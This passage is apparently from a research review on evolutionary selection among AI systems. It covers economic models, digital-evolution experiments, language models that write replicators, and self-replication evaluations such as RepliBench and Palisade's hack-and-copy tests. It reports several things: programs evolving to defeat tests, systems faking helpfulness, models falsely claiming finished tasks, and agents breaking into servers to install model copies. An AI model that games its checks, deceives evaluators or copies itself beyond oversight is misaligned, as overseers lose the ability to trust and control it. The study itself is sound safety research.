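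Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft of Ely and Szentes's paper, welcomed the draft as the first model of some of these claims but suggested several changes. One was to make each additional machine cost more to build than the last, which would make it harder for variants to spread. Ely and Szentes instead assume that doubling both machines and electricity doubles output. Another was to add richer contracts between people and machines, since people in that draft could only destroy the variants they detected. The latest public draft, apparently from January 2024, lets prices depend on the signal but keeps the assumption about output and has no such contracts.

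Each firm in the model is too small to affect prices, so it loses nothing when its machines slowly degrade the whole stock. A company that owned a large share of all machines would have fewer consumer goods to sell as the stock degraded, and so more reason to inspect its machines. This is an unusual benefit of concentration, though such a company might cause other problems.

In the stable equilibrium, electricity is also free, because nobody can earn anything by using it. The owners keep supplying it only because they have no other use for it in the model. Real owners could heat their homes or pump water with it, and would stop giving it away long before they ran out of consumer goods. They could still lose out if they no longer controlled the supply, but in the model they always do.

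Today's AI systems don't build their own hardware. Ely and Szentes intend the machines in their model partly as a simplified picture of AI that helps produce and promote more AI. That makes the model more relevant to an AI service that earns money for its own expansion, though someone still has to decide to spend the money on expansion.

### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao ask whether selection could favour AI systems that give up some of their growth to help people. In their model, each lineage is divided into self-directed instances, which put all their resources into making more copies, and helpful instances, which spend a fraction *c* of their resources on a service to people. Copies inherit the share of helpful instances, *f*, as part of the lineage's policy.

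Instances of the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault or power failure can stop all of them at once. The number that recover may then depend on whether people restore them. Helping people is a slight disadvantage in normal cycles, but it becomes an advantage after a failure if people prefer to restore the helpful instances.

Let *p* be the probability of a shared failure in a cycle of training and deployment. A helpful instance leaves *x₁* instances after a failure and *x₂* in a normal cycle, and a self-directed one leaves *y₁* and *y₂*. The lineage's long-run growth rate per cycle is

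p · ln(f·x₁ + (1 − f)·y₁) + (1 − p) · ln(f·x₂ + (1 − f)·y₂)

The formula uses logarithms because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next. A lineage that doubles nine times and then falls to zero is extinct, even if its average growth was high.

Suppose that with probability 0.9 the cycle is normal, and helpful instances multiply by 1.5 and self-directed ones by 2. With probability 0.1 there is a shared failure. People then restore every helpful instance and no self-directed ones, so the two groups multiply by 1 and 0. A lineage with a helpful share *f* has a growth rate of

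0.1 · ln(f) + 0.9 · ln(2 − 0.5f)

| Helpful share | Growth in a normal cycle | Growth in a failure | Long-run growth per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 2.00 | × 0 | extinct at the first failure |
| 10% | × 1.95 | × 0.10 | × 1.45 |
| 40% | × 1.80 | × 0.40 | × 1.55 |
| 70% | × 1.65 | × 0.70 | × 1.51 |
| 100% | × 1.50 | × 1.00 | × 1.44 |

Setting the slope of the growth rate to zero gives 0.1/f = 0.45/(2 − 0.5f), so the best share, *f*, is exactly 40%. Self-directed instances have higher average growth than helpful ones (1.8 per cycle compared with 1.45), but selection still favours lineages that mix the two.

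The advantage disappears if people restore systems without regard to how they behaved. If they restore half of each group after a failure, every lineage halves, whatever its helpful share. Helping then only slows a lineage's growth in normal cycles, so selection favours a helpful share of zero.

Helping people become richer or better at repairing AI systems doesn't change this if all lineages share the benefit. A lineage can depend completely on people and still do best by letting its competitors help them, so Samuel Butler's argument that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them is incomplete.

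The model assumes that people can treat two instances of the same lineage differently after a failure. But if the instances share weights, people will often reinstall the whole model or replace it with a competitor. They would then judge lineages by their overall records, and the best helpful share could be quite different from 40%.

### When helping stops paying

People will sometimes restore the wrong systems. Let *s* be the probability that they restore a helpful instance, and 1 − *s* the probability that they restore a self-directed one. The lineage may also be able to restore itself. Let *k* be its own capacity for restoration divided by the capacity that people provide. If *s* is above one half and people offer no rewards in normal cycles, selection favours a helpful share of

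f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + k) / (2s − 1)

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second grows when self-directed instances receive help they haven't earned, or when the lineage can recover without help.

In the example, *p* is 0.1, and *c* is 0.25 because helping reduces normal growth from 2 to 1.5. The favoured share is 40% with perfect targeting, about 29% with 90% targeting, 10% with 80% targeting, and zero below about 76%. Even with perfect targeting, it falls to zero when the lineage's own capacity for restoration reaches 44% of what people provide. AI systems can therefore lose their reason to help people well before they can manage without people's help.

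The limits are stricter when failures are rare. Lo and Zhao find that, with a failure probability of 2% per cycle and a helping cost of 10%, a lineage stops helping once its own capacity reaches about 20% of the human capacity. Even with no capacity of its own, it stops if targeting is less than about 86% accurate.

A lineage could also choose between using resources to help people and using them for its own recovery. Suppose that giving up 1% of its normal growth to prepare for its own recovery would give it a recovery capacity equal to 3% of its instances. Giving up the same amount to help people, with perfect targeting, would give it 4%, so selection favours helping. If better technology raised the return on its own preparations to 5%, the favoured helpful share would fall to zero. The change is abrupt because, in this model, a lineage gains nothing by keeping the less efficient form of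 insurance.

Population growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore a million instances and the population doubles, the help available per instance halves, while each lineage's own capacity per instance stays the same. If a population can grow without human restoration, the restoration available per instance will eventually become so small that helping is no longer worthwhile. But if one software patch repairs every copy, a larger population doesn't reduce the help each copy gets.

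Copies that act together would stop helping people at a much lower level of autonomy than copies that choose independently. In Lo and Zhao's main model, instances of one lineage choose independently, so 40% can help while 60% do not. If they all have to make the same choice, complete helpfulness does best in the example only while the lineage's own recovery capacity is below about 8% of the human capacity, compared with 44% for independent copies.

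If people give a well-targeted bonus in normal cycles that makes up for what instances lose by helping, selection favours lineages in which every instance helps. In the example, a perfectly targeted bonus worth 25% of an instance's normal growth would be enough. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of targeting in place of relatedness.

### Who pays for the targeting

Finding out which AI systems have helped people takes time and money. A hospital that investigates its systems carefully before restoring them pays the full cost, but other hospitals also benefit if this makes AI systems more helpful. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and people often provide too little of it because they hope others will pay.

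Lo and Zhao model selection among humans who help AI systems. Some people choose which systems to help, while others help any system and avoid the burden of choosing. If everyone shares the benefit equally, the selective people grow more slowly in number and their share of the population falls towards zero, which removes the incentive for AI systems to help people.

Targeting can survive if the people who do it keep some of the benefit, for example because their own AI systems treat them better. But enough people must also do it from the start. If only one customer in a thousand is careful, that customer barely affects which AI systems spread and gets almost nothing in return. If most customers are careful, AI systems become more helpful and each customer gains more by being careful.

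People seem unlikely to lose the habit of careful evaluation through differences in how many children they have. Lo and Zhao assume 25 to 120 AI cycles per human generation, so most of the relevant competition would happen within one lifetime. The free-rider problem could arise much sooner among firms, because a firm that skips evaluation saves money immediately. Governments often solve such problems by taxing everyone to pay for inspections, but the model leaves this out.

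### How much help is enough

Selection could favour some help for people while the AI population as a whole still harmed them. In Lo and Zhao's model, the human population grows at the rate

g + E · [f·b − (1 − f)·d]

where *g* is its growth rate without AI, *b* is the benefit from helpful instances and *d* is the harm from self-directed ones. The exposure *E* increases as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If exposure can increase without limit, the human population keeps growing only if *f* is above d/(b + d).

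If a self-directed instance does as much harm as a helpful instance does good, people need more than 50% of instances to be helpful. The 40% in the example is enough only if a self-directed instance does less than two thirds as much harm as a helpful one does good. Help can therefore be common, and even favoured by selection, while people are dying out.

In the model, AI systems can drive the human population to zero only if they can recover without people. If they cannot, a shrinking human population restores fewer of them after they fail, so the AI population collapses and people recover. This supports part of Butler's argument about dependence, but that dependence gives people only limited protection. In one simulation, the human population repeatedly declines and recovers, and the proof does not rule out very large declines.

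When AI systems can grow by themselves, chance can decide the outcome. More people can provide more help after failures, which makes helpfulness more valuable to AI lineages, and more helpful AI lets the human population grow further. The same process can run in reverse. In 52% of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, the share of helpful AI rose high enough within ten human generations to secure human growth. In two runs with opposite outcomes, the one that secured human growth had five failures in its first human generation and the other had one. Early failures gave people time by slowing the growth of the AI population.

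Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative. They assumed that AI systems could not restore themselves, yet the favoured share was high enough for human survival in only 2.4% of the combinations. A reward worth 20% of normal growth raised this to 36.4%. Nobody knows how likely the different parameter values are, so these percentages are not probabilities of human survival, but they suggest that rewards in normal cycles would protect people more reliably than help after rare failures would.

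### Controlling which systems multiply

People can also restrict systems that behave badly, as breeders do. In a separate version of the model without shared failures, Lo and Zhao compare four kinds of AI system: those that are helpful, those that are openly self-directed, those that pretend to be helpful, and those that copy themselves outside human control.

Suppose that genuine help reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15% and escaping by 20%, and that evaluators misjudge one honest system in ten. If the penalty for bad behaviour is a 10% cut in growth, openly self-directed systems still grow fastest. At 30%, genuinely helpful systems grow fastest. At 90%, systems that pretend to be helpful grow fastest, because mistaken penalties slow genuinely helpful systems so much. Only penalties between about 12% and 56% favour genuine help. Reducing the number of mistakes widens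 this range, as does increasing the growth lost by pretending.

Enforcing the penalties also requires people who can still evaluate and restrict AI systems without relying on them. Lo and Zhao treat this independence as another kind of insurance. If independence reduces a group's growth by 30% but is needed in only 10% of human generations, selection favours keeping a third of the group independent. As AI failures become rarer, that share falls, and people gradually lose the ability to enforce penalties.

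If control ends, the helpfulness it produced may not last. With untargeted restoration and a 5% disadvantage per cycle from helping, the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed systems falls by about 92% over 50 normal cycles, or one human generation. With targeted restoration, the change can be much slower. In three simulated cases, the AI population took a median of 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations, to approach the favoured share. Much of the model assumes that this adjustment is immediate, so its very long-run predictions are of little use for predicting the next few decades.

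### Systems that design their successors

Most of these models limit lineages to a fixed set of behaviours. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, each program instead designs new programs, which form the branches of an infinite tree. People still set each program's fitness by allocating compute, but they don't choose which programs it designs.

When programs design their successors, a program's long-run success depends on the quality of its descendants as well as its own. Suppose program A doubles in number in its first generation, but its successors halve in each later generation. Program B and all its successors multiply by 1.2 each generation. After two generations, A's lineage is back to its original size, while B's is 1.44 times as large. Without further assumptions, nothing guarantees that programs will design good successors, so average fitness can fall towards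 zero.

Kenneth Harris, who developed the model, shows that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which can only copy itself. Locked copies preserve each success while other programs continue to explore.

This is good for people only if fitness measures what they want. Harris considers evaluators who reward the sum of a program's real ability and its success at deceiving them. If programs can improve at each independently, the population approaches the maximum for both. Even an honest program with the highest possible ability loses to an equally able one that deceives its evaluators. The conclusion could change if deception reduced a program's ability, or if evaluators sometimes caught it and cut off the program's compute. Automatic tests would remove the advantage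 of deceiving human judges, but programs might still exploit the tests.

Letting AI systems search for improvements could cause such errors sooner. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, each agent creates several variants of itself, evaluates them and keeps the best. Creating more variants speeds up improvement, but if the evaluation has the wrong target, the agent also reaches the wrong behaviour faster. Suppose the best strategy is to choose one action 70% of the time, but the evaluator rewards choosing it 50% of the time. An agent that meets this target perfectly loses about 8% of its growth per generation, and more search cannot recover the loss. Competition with better-adapted lineages could eventually correct the mistake, though perhaps slowly.

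Harris's model leaves out communication and strategy between AI systems, so it cannot show whether they would form clans or respond to human oversight. It also describes averages, and a population in which nearly every program was excellent could still be dangerous if a single program could cause a catastrophe.

### Where the models disagree

In both economic models, selection can favour AI systems that serve people only if people can recognise these systems and give them more resources than others. Competition between AI systems is not enough in either model, even when people still control something the systems need.

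However, the two models differ on how accurate people have to be. In Ely and Szentes's market, any error eventually ruins the economy, while in Lo and Zhao's example selection still favours some help when people are wrong a fifth of the time. This is because the models penalise small steps towards self-promotion differently. A very small step in the market carries almost no risk of detection, whereas a lineage that becomes slightly less helpful in Lo and Zhao's model loses a proportionate amount of help after the next failure. Stricter rules in the market, like the lower limit of 1.08, would make the two models much more alike.

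How customers and regulators respond to slight misbehaviour therefore matters. If they ignore an AI agent that spends 1% too much on its own expansion and react only at 10%, the market model is the better guide. If they respond in proportion to the overspending, small deviations give the agent no advantage. Neither model uses data on these responses.

The other important quantities are also unmeasured. Ely and Szentes don't estimate how large monitoring errors are, or how often AI software diverts resources to its own spread. Lo and Zhao's model needs failures that eliminate every copy of a lineage, with nobody restoring it, and they note that no such failure has been recorded. They also lack estimates of how much AI activity affects human population growth. Their thresholds show which changes would make helping people less worthwhile, but not how close today's AI systems are to those thresholds.

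## Experiments with programs and models that evolve

Since about 1990, researchers have let programs copy themselves inside a computer and compete for its processor time and memory. Unlike the economic models, these experiments record selection acting on real software. But most of the programs gain only by reproducing. The results therefore show what competition can produce, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would do so in an industry where customers pay for useful work.

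### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a system that the biologist Thomas Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions. The program only copied itself, and the memory had room for 60,000 instructions. Each copy got its own turns on the processor. No program could overwrite another, but any program could read and run its neighbours' code. Once the memory was 80% full, Tierra began deleting programs, mainly the oldest and those that made the most errors. It also flipped a random bit once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, or about once for every 12 to 31 copies of the original program.

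Soon about 375 programs filled Tierra's memory. After that, a program typically copied itself only once before Tierra deleted it, as we would expect at the Malthusian limit.

Within a few million instructions, much shorter programs usually appeared. In Ray's main example, one flipped bit turned the marker at the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and left the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring could reproduce only by running a neighbour's copying routine. Ray called them parasites, although they harmed their hosts only by competing with them.

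Programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites, and parasites of 51 instructions evolved a way around it. Programs that Ray called hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite captured the parasite's processor time and used it to copy itself, which drove the parasites to extinction.

The surviving programs in Tierra were close relatives, and some evolved to reproduce only with help from similar neighbours. Cheaters 27 instructions long then settled between these neighbours and captured the processor as one passed it to the other. This suggests that a clan of copies may not stay united just because its members are related. But copying errors produced the cheaters in Tierra, and a clan that copied its members exactly would not produce defectors this way.

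The whole sequence took about a billion instructions. On the larger computers that Ray used for long runs, this was roughly 17 hours.

Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* explains that Tierra's rule for sharing processor time had a large effect on what evolved. When every program got equal turns, short programs had an advantage because they finished copying sooner. The shortest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. When Ray instead gave long programs more time per instruction, the programs in one population grew to more than 23,000 instructions each. Ray influenced these results by setting the rule, without choosing any of the programs himself. Owners of AI hardware have similar influence over which systems multiply, as long as the systems cannot get hardware elsewhere.

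Tierra was also unusually well suited to evolution. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it, so Ray designed a language that tolerated errors better. The programs could run only on a simulated computer, partly because Ray worried that programs evolving on real machines might become viruses that were hard to eradicate.

### Programs that passed their tests

Avida, a later system, also rewards work. A program that carries out certain logical operations runs faster, and so reproduces faster. The hardest operation in one experiment was checking whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the ability to do this evolved in about half the populations. Some of the mutations along the way were harmful, and two halved a program's fitness. A complex ability can therefore evolve even if some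 of the steps towards it reduce fitness.

Another Avida experiment is more relevant to AI safety. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop programs from evolving to reproduce faster, so he paused the system at every mutation and measured the mutant's reproduction speed in a separate test environment. If it reproduced faster than its parent, he deleted it. Speeds stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs.

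Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Some programs responded by sometimes skipping the work that sped them up. A program that did this work half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still benefit from the work afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking how fast each lineage reproduced in the main environment and deleting any program that would outpace its ancestors.

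Boudry and Friederich argued that a system would already have to be selfish before it subverted its own selection. Ofria's programs had no aims and did not know they were being tested, yet selection produced behaviour that defeated the test. This required only variation, a test that differed from normal operation, and a penalty for failing. AI developers also discard versions that fail tests, but they test far fewer versions, and developers who know about the problem can look for it.

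Lehman and colleagues describe other cases in which researchers evolved programs towards a goal and got a result they didn't intend. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, was given a list-sorting program to fix. It made the program always return an empty list, which passed because the test counted an empty list as sorted. In another experiment, a program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring system then gave perfect marks to that program and all its competitors. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

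These failures occurred while humans controlled the breeding, and the researchers eventually fixed them by changing the tests or forbidding some behaviour. They could do so because they noticed the problems and could rerun the experiments. The collection doesn't show how common such failures are, since Lehman and colleagues picked 32 surprising stories from 90 submissions.

A more encouraging result comes from Aevol, a system in which digital organisms could release a substance that helped their neighbours but made them less likely to reproduce. When researchers increased this penalty, most populations soon lost the genes for the substance, but a few kept them through many repeated runs. In those populations, the helpful genes overlapped with genes the organisms needed to live, so a mutation that removed one usually damaged the other. By analogy, an AI system's helpfulness might survive selection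 against it if the same weights also produced abilities the system needed. Nobody has shown this in large models.

### Replicators from random code

Ray wrote Tierra's first replicator by hand, but in *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024) started with random code. They generated 131,072 random 64-byte strings, then repeatedly joined two, ran the result as a program and separated the halves. A program could rewrite itself or its partner as it ran. The researchers didn't score or select programs, but self-replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. They took over in only 3 of 1,000 much shorter runs. No replicators appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with just one instruction, so the result depends on the language.

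The original paper argued that interaction between programs was an effective way of finding replicators, but members of the same team have since revised this explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested it with a detector that finds a replicator when it first appears, not after it takes over. The interacting programs produced one after about 5 million programs on average. Random strings took 29 million, but random strings in which about half the bytes were valid instructions took only 450,000. A further small adjustment to this mix cut the number to 94,000. Random mutation with the adjusted mix found a replicator after 1.9 million programs, even when the researchers changed only one byte in 200 at each step.

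Random search can therefore find a replicator in this language. But programs must still interact for a replicator to take over, because it spreads by writing copies of itself over other programs. Advanced AI would not need a replicator to arise by chance, because people already build systems that could copy themselves. The lesson for AI is that a single working replicator, once it exists, can fill the available memory even though nobody selected it.

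### Programs that can steal energy

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) made computation the scarce resource. They started with 16,384 random programs of 32 bytes, written in a modified version of the machine code for the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. In each round, every program received 24 units of energy and was paired with another. Each instruction used one unit. The program with more energy also ran faster, so if it had 60 units and its partner had 20, it executed three quarters of the instructions. A program reproduced by overwriting its partner with its own code.

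Programs can also use an instruction called STEAL. If a program takes 16 units from its partner, it gains only 12.8, and the other 3.2 disappear. Suppose reproducing costs 11 units, about the minimum in this system. The change in a program's energy over one round is then:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

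A program gains 12.8 units by stealing, whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other end up with less than two that don't. In standard models of this dilemma, stealing takes over when partners meet at random and have no memory of each other. Stealing stayed rare in the main experiments. Programs that stole tended to drain the energy that both partners needed to run, so the stealing programs ran more slowly and often failed to finish copying themselves. Programs that didn't steal built up reserves over several rounds and could overwrite a stealing program before it finished.

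The waste is only part of the explanation. In separate runs, Jha and colleagues varied how much of the stolen energy reached the thief. Thieves made up about 21% of the population when they received a quarter of the energy they stole, and about 20% when they received nearly all of it.

In a simplified model where programs could steal energy from each other, the order of events determined whether thieves took over. They did if reproduction depended on how much energy programs had after an encounter. If it depended on their energy before the encounter, programs that didn't steal took over, because a thief could not immediately turn its gains into offspring. When the order could itself evolve, cooperation won as long as mutual theft did not increase total energy.

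Other changes to the rules had equally large effects. When some places supplied much more energy than others, populations whose programs interacted with random partners collapsed into simple programs with little energy, while populations whose programs met only their neighbours stayed productive. In another version, the program with more energy always ran first, and programs stopped receiving free energy once their reserves passed a certain level. Stealing spread through much of that population. When Jha and colleagues took the energy for each operation from the program whose memory the operation used, sharing spread instead. Because the results depend so heavily on the rules, it is hard to predict whether AI systems competing for compute would cooperate.

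"Cooperation" also has a narrow meaning here. A cooperative program doesn't steal energy, but it still reproduces by erasing its partner. The experiment shows that selection can protect a shared resource, but not that it protects the weaker party. It is even less reassuring about people, because theft in this simulated world limits itself by slowing down the thief as well as the victim. An AI system that took electricity from a town would not be slowed down by the town's loss of power.

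In a last experiment, programs could earn energy by adding two numbers, either alone or in a joint version that rewarded both partners. If both did the joint task, each earned 20% more than if both worked alone, but a program earned most by working alone while its partner did the joint task. The populations nevertheless came to favour the joint task. They solved fewer problems of either kind when free energy was plentiful. Lo and Zhao's model similarly implies that AI systems lose much of their reason to help people if they can get what they need without helping.

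### Language models that train their offspring

The programs in these experiments are far simpler than a language model. Hintze asked whether a language model could itself be the replicator, and compared five ways it might reproduce:

| Method | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The exact weights | None | Replicates but cannot evolve |
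| Write a program that trains the offspring | The program | Writing errors | Tiny models evolve |
| Copy the weights with random changes | The changed weights | The random changes | Populations die out, stop varying or barely improve |
| Teach the offspring with the parent's output | The program and some of the parent's knowledge | Writing errors | The program passes on well, the knowledge poorly |
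| Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy | The weights and a training text | Changes to the text | Not tested |

In the second method, the model writes out a program that Hintze calls its genome. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 characters long. Running the genome trains a new model with about 1.2 million weights to recite the same genome in response to the phrase "Let there be life!" The computer then gives the new model that phrase and runs whatever it writes. The model chooses each character partly at random, so it sometimes makes mistakes, which act as mutations.

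Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The rest failed, in one case because the program saved its model under a misspelled file name. To check that offspring could inherit changes, Hintze added 1,027 characters of comments, which the computer ignores. In one surviving mutant, "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling.

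An average of 72% exact copies means about one error in 5,400 characters, if errors are independent. At that rate, a genome ten times as long would produce exact copies less than 4% of the time. Longer programs therefore need much more accurate copying to survive.

Hintze asked nine leading models to write such a genome from a description of the task, and five produced one whose offspring also reproduced. Two of seven mid-sized open-weight models also succeeded, the smaller of which had 27 billion weights, but none of the eighteen models that Hintze ran locally did. The provider's safety filter blocked a direct request to Claude Opus 5.5, even though the same model had written the first genome as Hintze's coding assistant.

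### What selection improved

To see whether selection could improve these models, Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor replicator. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Each model had the same compute budget and could produce offspring only with what remained after its own training. The first model had enough left for 24 offspring, of which about 1.3 were exact copies on average. For three generations, no more than 12 of the 100 models could reproduce.

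After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Most of the improvement came from two mutations. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings. By chance, this made the model slightly larger in one case and faster to learn in the other.

Hintze also tested whether a lineage could improve at something other than copying. One genome carried a table of 64 letters that controlled the player in a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. Hintze selected for game score and made the genome vary mainly the table's letters. The lineage played perfectly after 107 steps, which took 75 minutes on one graphics processor.

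Content decayed when it did not affect selection. One genome carried a short story, which shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 characters over 300 steps as errors built up. Another carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France. Its model could answer questions about all 100 at first, but only 84 after 300 steps. In the game-playing lineage, even parts of the copying program got worse, because selection depended only on the game score.

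Safety training could decay in the same way, without being a disadvantage, if a lineage changed randomly and its behaviour towards people did not affect how many copies it left. Commercial AI differs because customers and developers select for some kinds of good behaviour. Those kinds should last longer than qualities that nobody checks.

### Why exact copying stops evolution

Selection improved these models mostly by reducing their mutation rate. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a lineage that copies itself more accurately immediately leaves more working offspring. Useful mutations are rare, and their benefits come later. Lehman and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which digital organisms could evolve their own mutation rate. The researchers expected this to speed up adaptation, but selection turned mutation off, which helped in the short term but prevented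 later improvement.

Living things cannot copy their genes perfectly, because greater accuracy takes more energy and chance interferes with selection for very small improvements. The populations that disabled their own mutations showed that software can copy itself exactly. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero, all 80 populations in that test died out, either because harmful mutations accumulated or because too few offspring differed from their parents.

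A large model that spread by making exact copies of its weight file would not evolve, but selection could still act on existing differences between models. If ten different models spread this way, the fastest could crowd out the other nine, but it would not change however long it kept spreading.

Müller and colleagues' comparison with antibiotic resistance doesn't fit a population of exact copies, because a defence that reliably stops one copy should stop them all. Exact copying would also preserve a model's safety training, along with any flaws.

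But lineages can still vary through fine-tuning and through the prompts and notes that agents carry. Hintze's result rules out one route to evolution, but not these, which today's agents could use most easily.

### The cost of teaching a successor

A large model's knowledge is much too big to fit in a genome that the model could write out, so Hintze tested whether a parent model could teach its offspring. The experiment used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of the smallest pretrained language models. The parent generated text, and a new model with random weights learned to predict what the parent would write. Hintze also trained both models to write out a genome containing the teaching program.

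The offspring learned the genome quickly, and after about a billion tokens of training, most of the genomes it wrote worked. It learned much less of what its parent knew. After two billion tokens, it scored above chance on a set of standard tests, but by only about a third of its parent's margin. Hintze projects that this share would level off at about 41% even with 100 billion tokens, although the data can't rule out further improvement. The offspring did worst on material that the parent rarely wrote about unprompted, and Hintze expects each new generation to lose more.

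Training an offspring on two billion tokens took about two days on an H200, a data-centre processor, or three on a high-end consumer graphics card. At two days per generation, the 107 steps that produced the perfect game player would take at least seven months, and selection needs more than one offspring per generation. Hintze estimates that producing 100 better-trained offspring would take about four and a half years on one consumer card. A large company could afford to do this but would have little reason to, since copying a model's file is faster and loses nothing.

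The models that can write a replicator are also larger than those that can be taught with little compute. The smallest model that wrote a working genome was 45 times the size of the one in the teaching experiment. Cheaper hardware or better training methods could close this gap, and people could supply a small model with a genome, as Hintze did.

For now, Hintze is more concerned about very small models, which are already practical to evolve. Someone could select them for exploiting a security weakness instead of catching blocks. Such a model could be a nuisance without general intelligence, and unlike an ordinary computer virus, it could change without a programmer rewriting it.

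## Tests of self-copying and a model of when copies multiply

A large language model can reproduce without training a successor, by copying its weight file to another computer and starting the copy there. Exact copies do not evolve, but they can still multiply. Researchers have tested how well models can copy themselves without human help, mostly by measuring how often attempts succeed. The number of copies would also depend on how fast people found and removed them, which nobody has measured.

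### Testing the steps separately

To spread without help, a system has to get hold of its weights, obtain money or hardware, install itself, and keep running without people regaining control. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tests these four abilities separately, using 86 tasks in 20 families.

The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when tested only on the hardest versions. This scoring is generous, because a task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model with a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts has about a 7% chance of succeeding on a single attempt. A system that needed to complete four such steps in a row, with one try at each, would succeed about twice in 100,000 runs. Real systems could often try again, unless a failure alerted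 someone.

Models were good at renting computers through cloud providers' websites, and they persuaded some simulated people to give them money. None passed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

Tests of separate steps are more useful for ruling out self-replication than for establishing it, because a system that can't do one necessary step probably can't do the whole job, but a system that can do every step may still fail to combine them. Even a low score isn't fully reassuring, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they never started, and others refused to continue once they noticed the environment was simulated.

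### Copying to a machine the system can already use

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the whole process of self-copying in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They connected 32 language models to the same software for running commands and asked each system to set up a separate, working copy of itself on another device. The systems had access to that device but no instructions on how to copy themselves. Each system had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once.

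Larger models succeeded more often, with the success rate rising from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 40%. A system that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten trials about 35% of the time, so some of the other 21 systems may have had the ability too.

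OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently tested stronger models and reported that the models could do only a few of the main steps. Pan and colleagues object that neither company published enough detail about the software around its models for others to repeat the tests. A model that fails with one set of software may succeed with another, so a failed test shows only that the model could not copy itself with the software it had.

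Pan and colleagues mainly used models with downloadable weights. A closed model such as GPT-4o runs on its developer's servers. A program that calls the model stops working if the developer shuts those servers down, so copying the program alone would not free the system from the developer's control.

### Breaking into the target first

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research told agents to break into a server, copy a language model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. The Fudan systems did not have to break into anything. The Palisade researchers counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests.

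| Model doing the copying | Model it installed | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
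| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The 81% is the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 copied another model, not itself. Claude had no access to its own weights, so it installed Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In evolutionary terms, Claude's skill increased the fitness of the Qwen lineage but not its own. Qwen was also much worse at the task than Claude, so a chain of copies that Claude started would continue at Qwen's lower success rate.

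These rates leave out runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it succeeded in 7% of all runs. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15% of all runs. Refusals would probably slow a model that spread by accident, but they offer little protection against someone who releases an open model deliberately, because anyone with the weights can remove its safety training by fine-tuning it.

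Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could copy themselves to more servers. When refusals are excluded, copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second server and 6% against a third. Each server had a different weakness, so the lower rates may reflect differences between the targets. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

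Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If every system made one copy an hour and none stopped, a single system would become more than a million within 20 hours. That could not happen in practice, because few servers on the internet have the right processors, and fewer still are easy to break into. Air and colleagues told their agents which server to attack, and think finding suitable servers would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

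### Spreading through cheap devices

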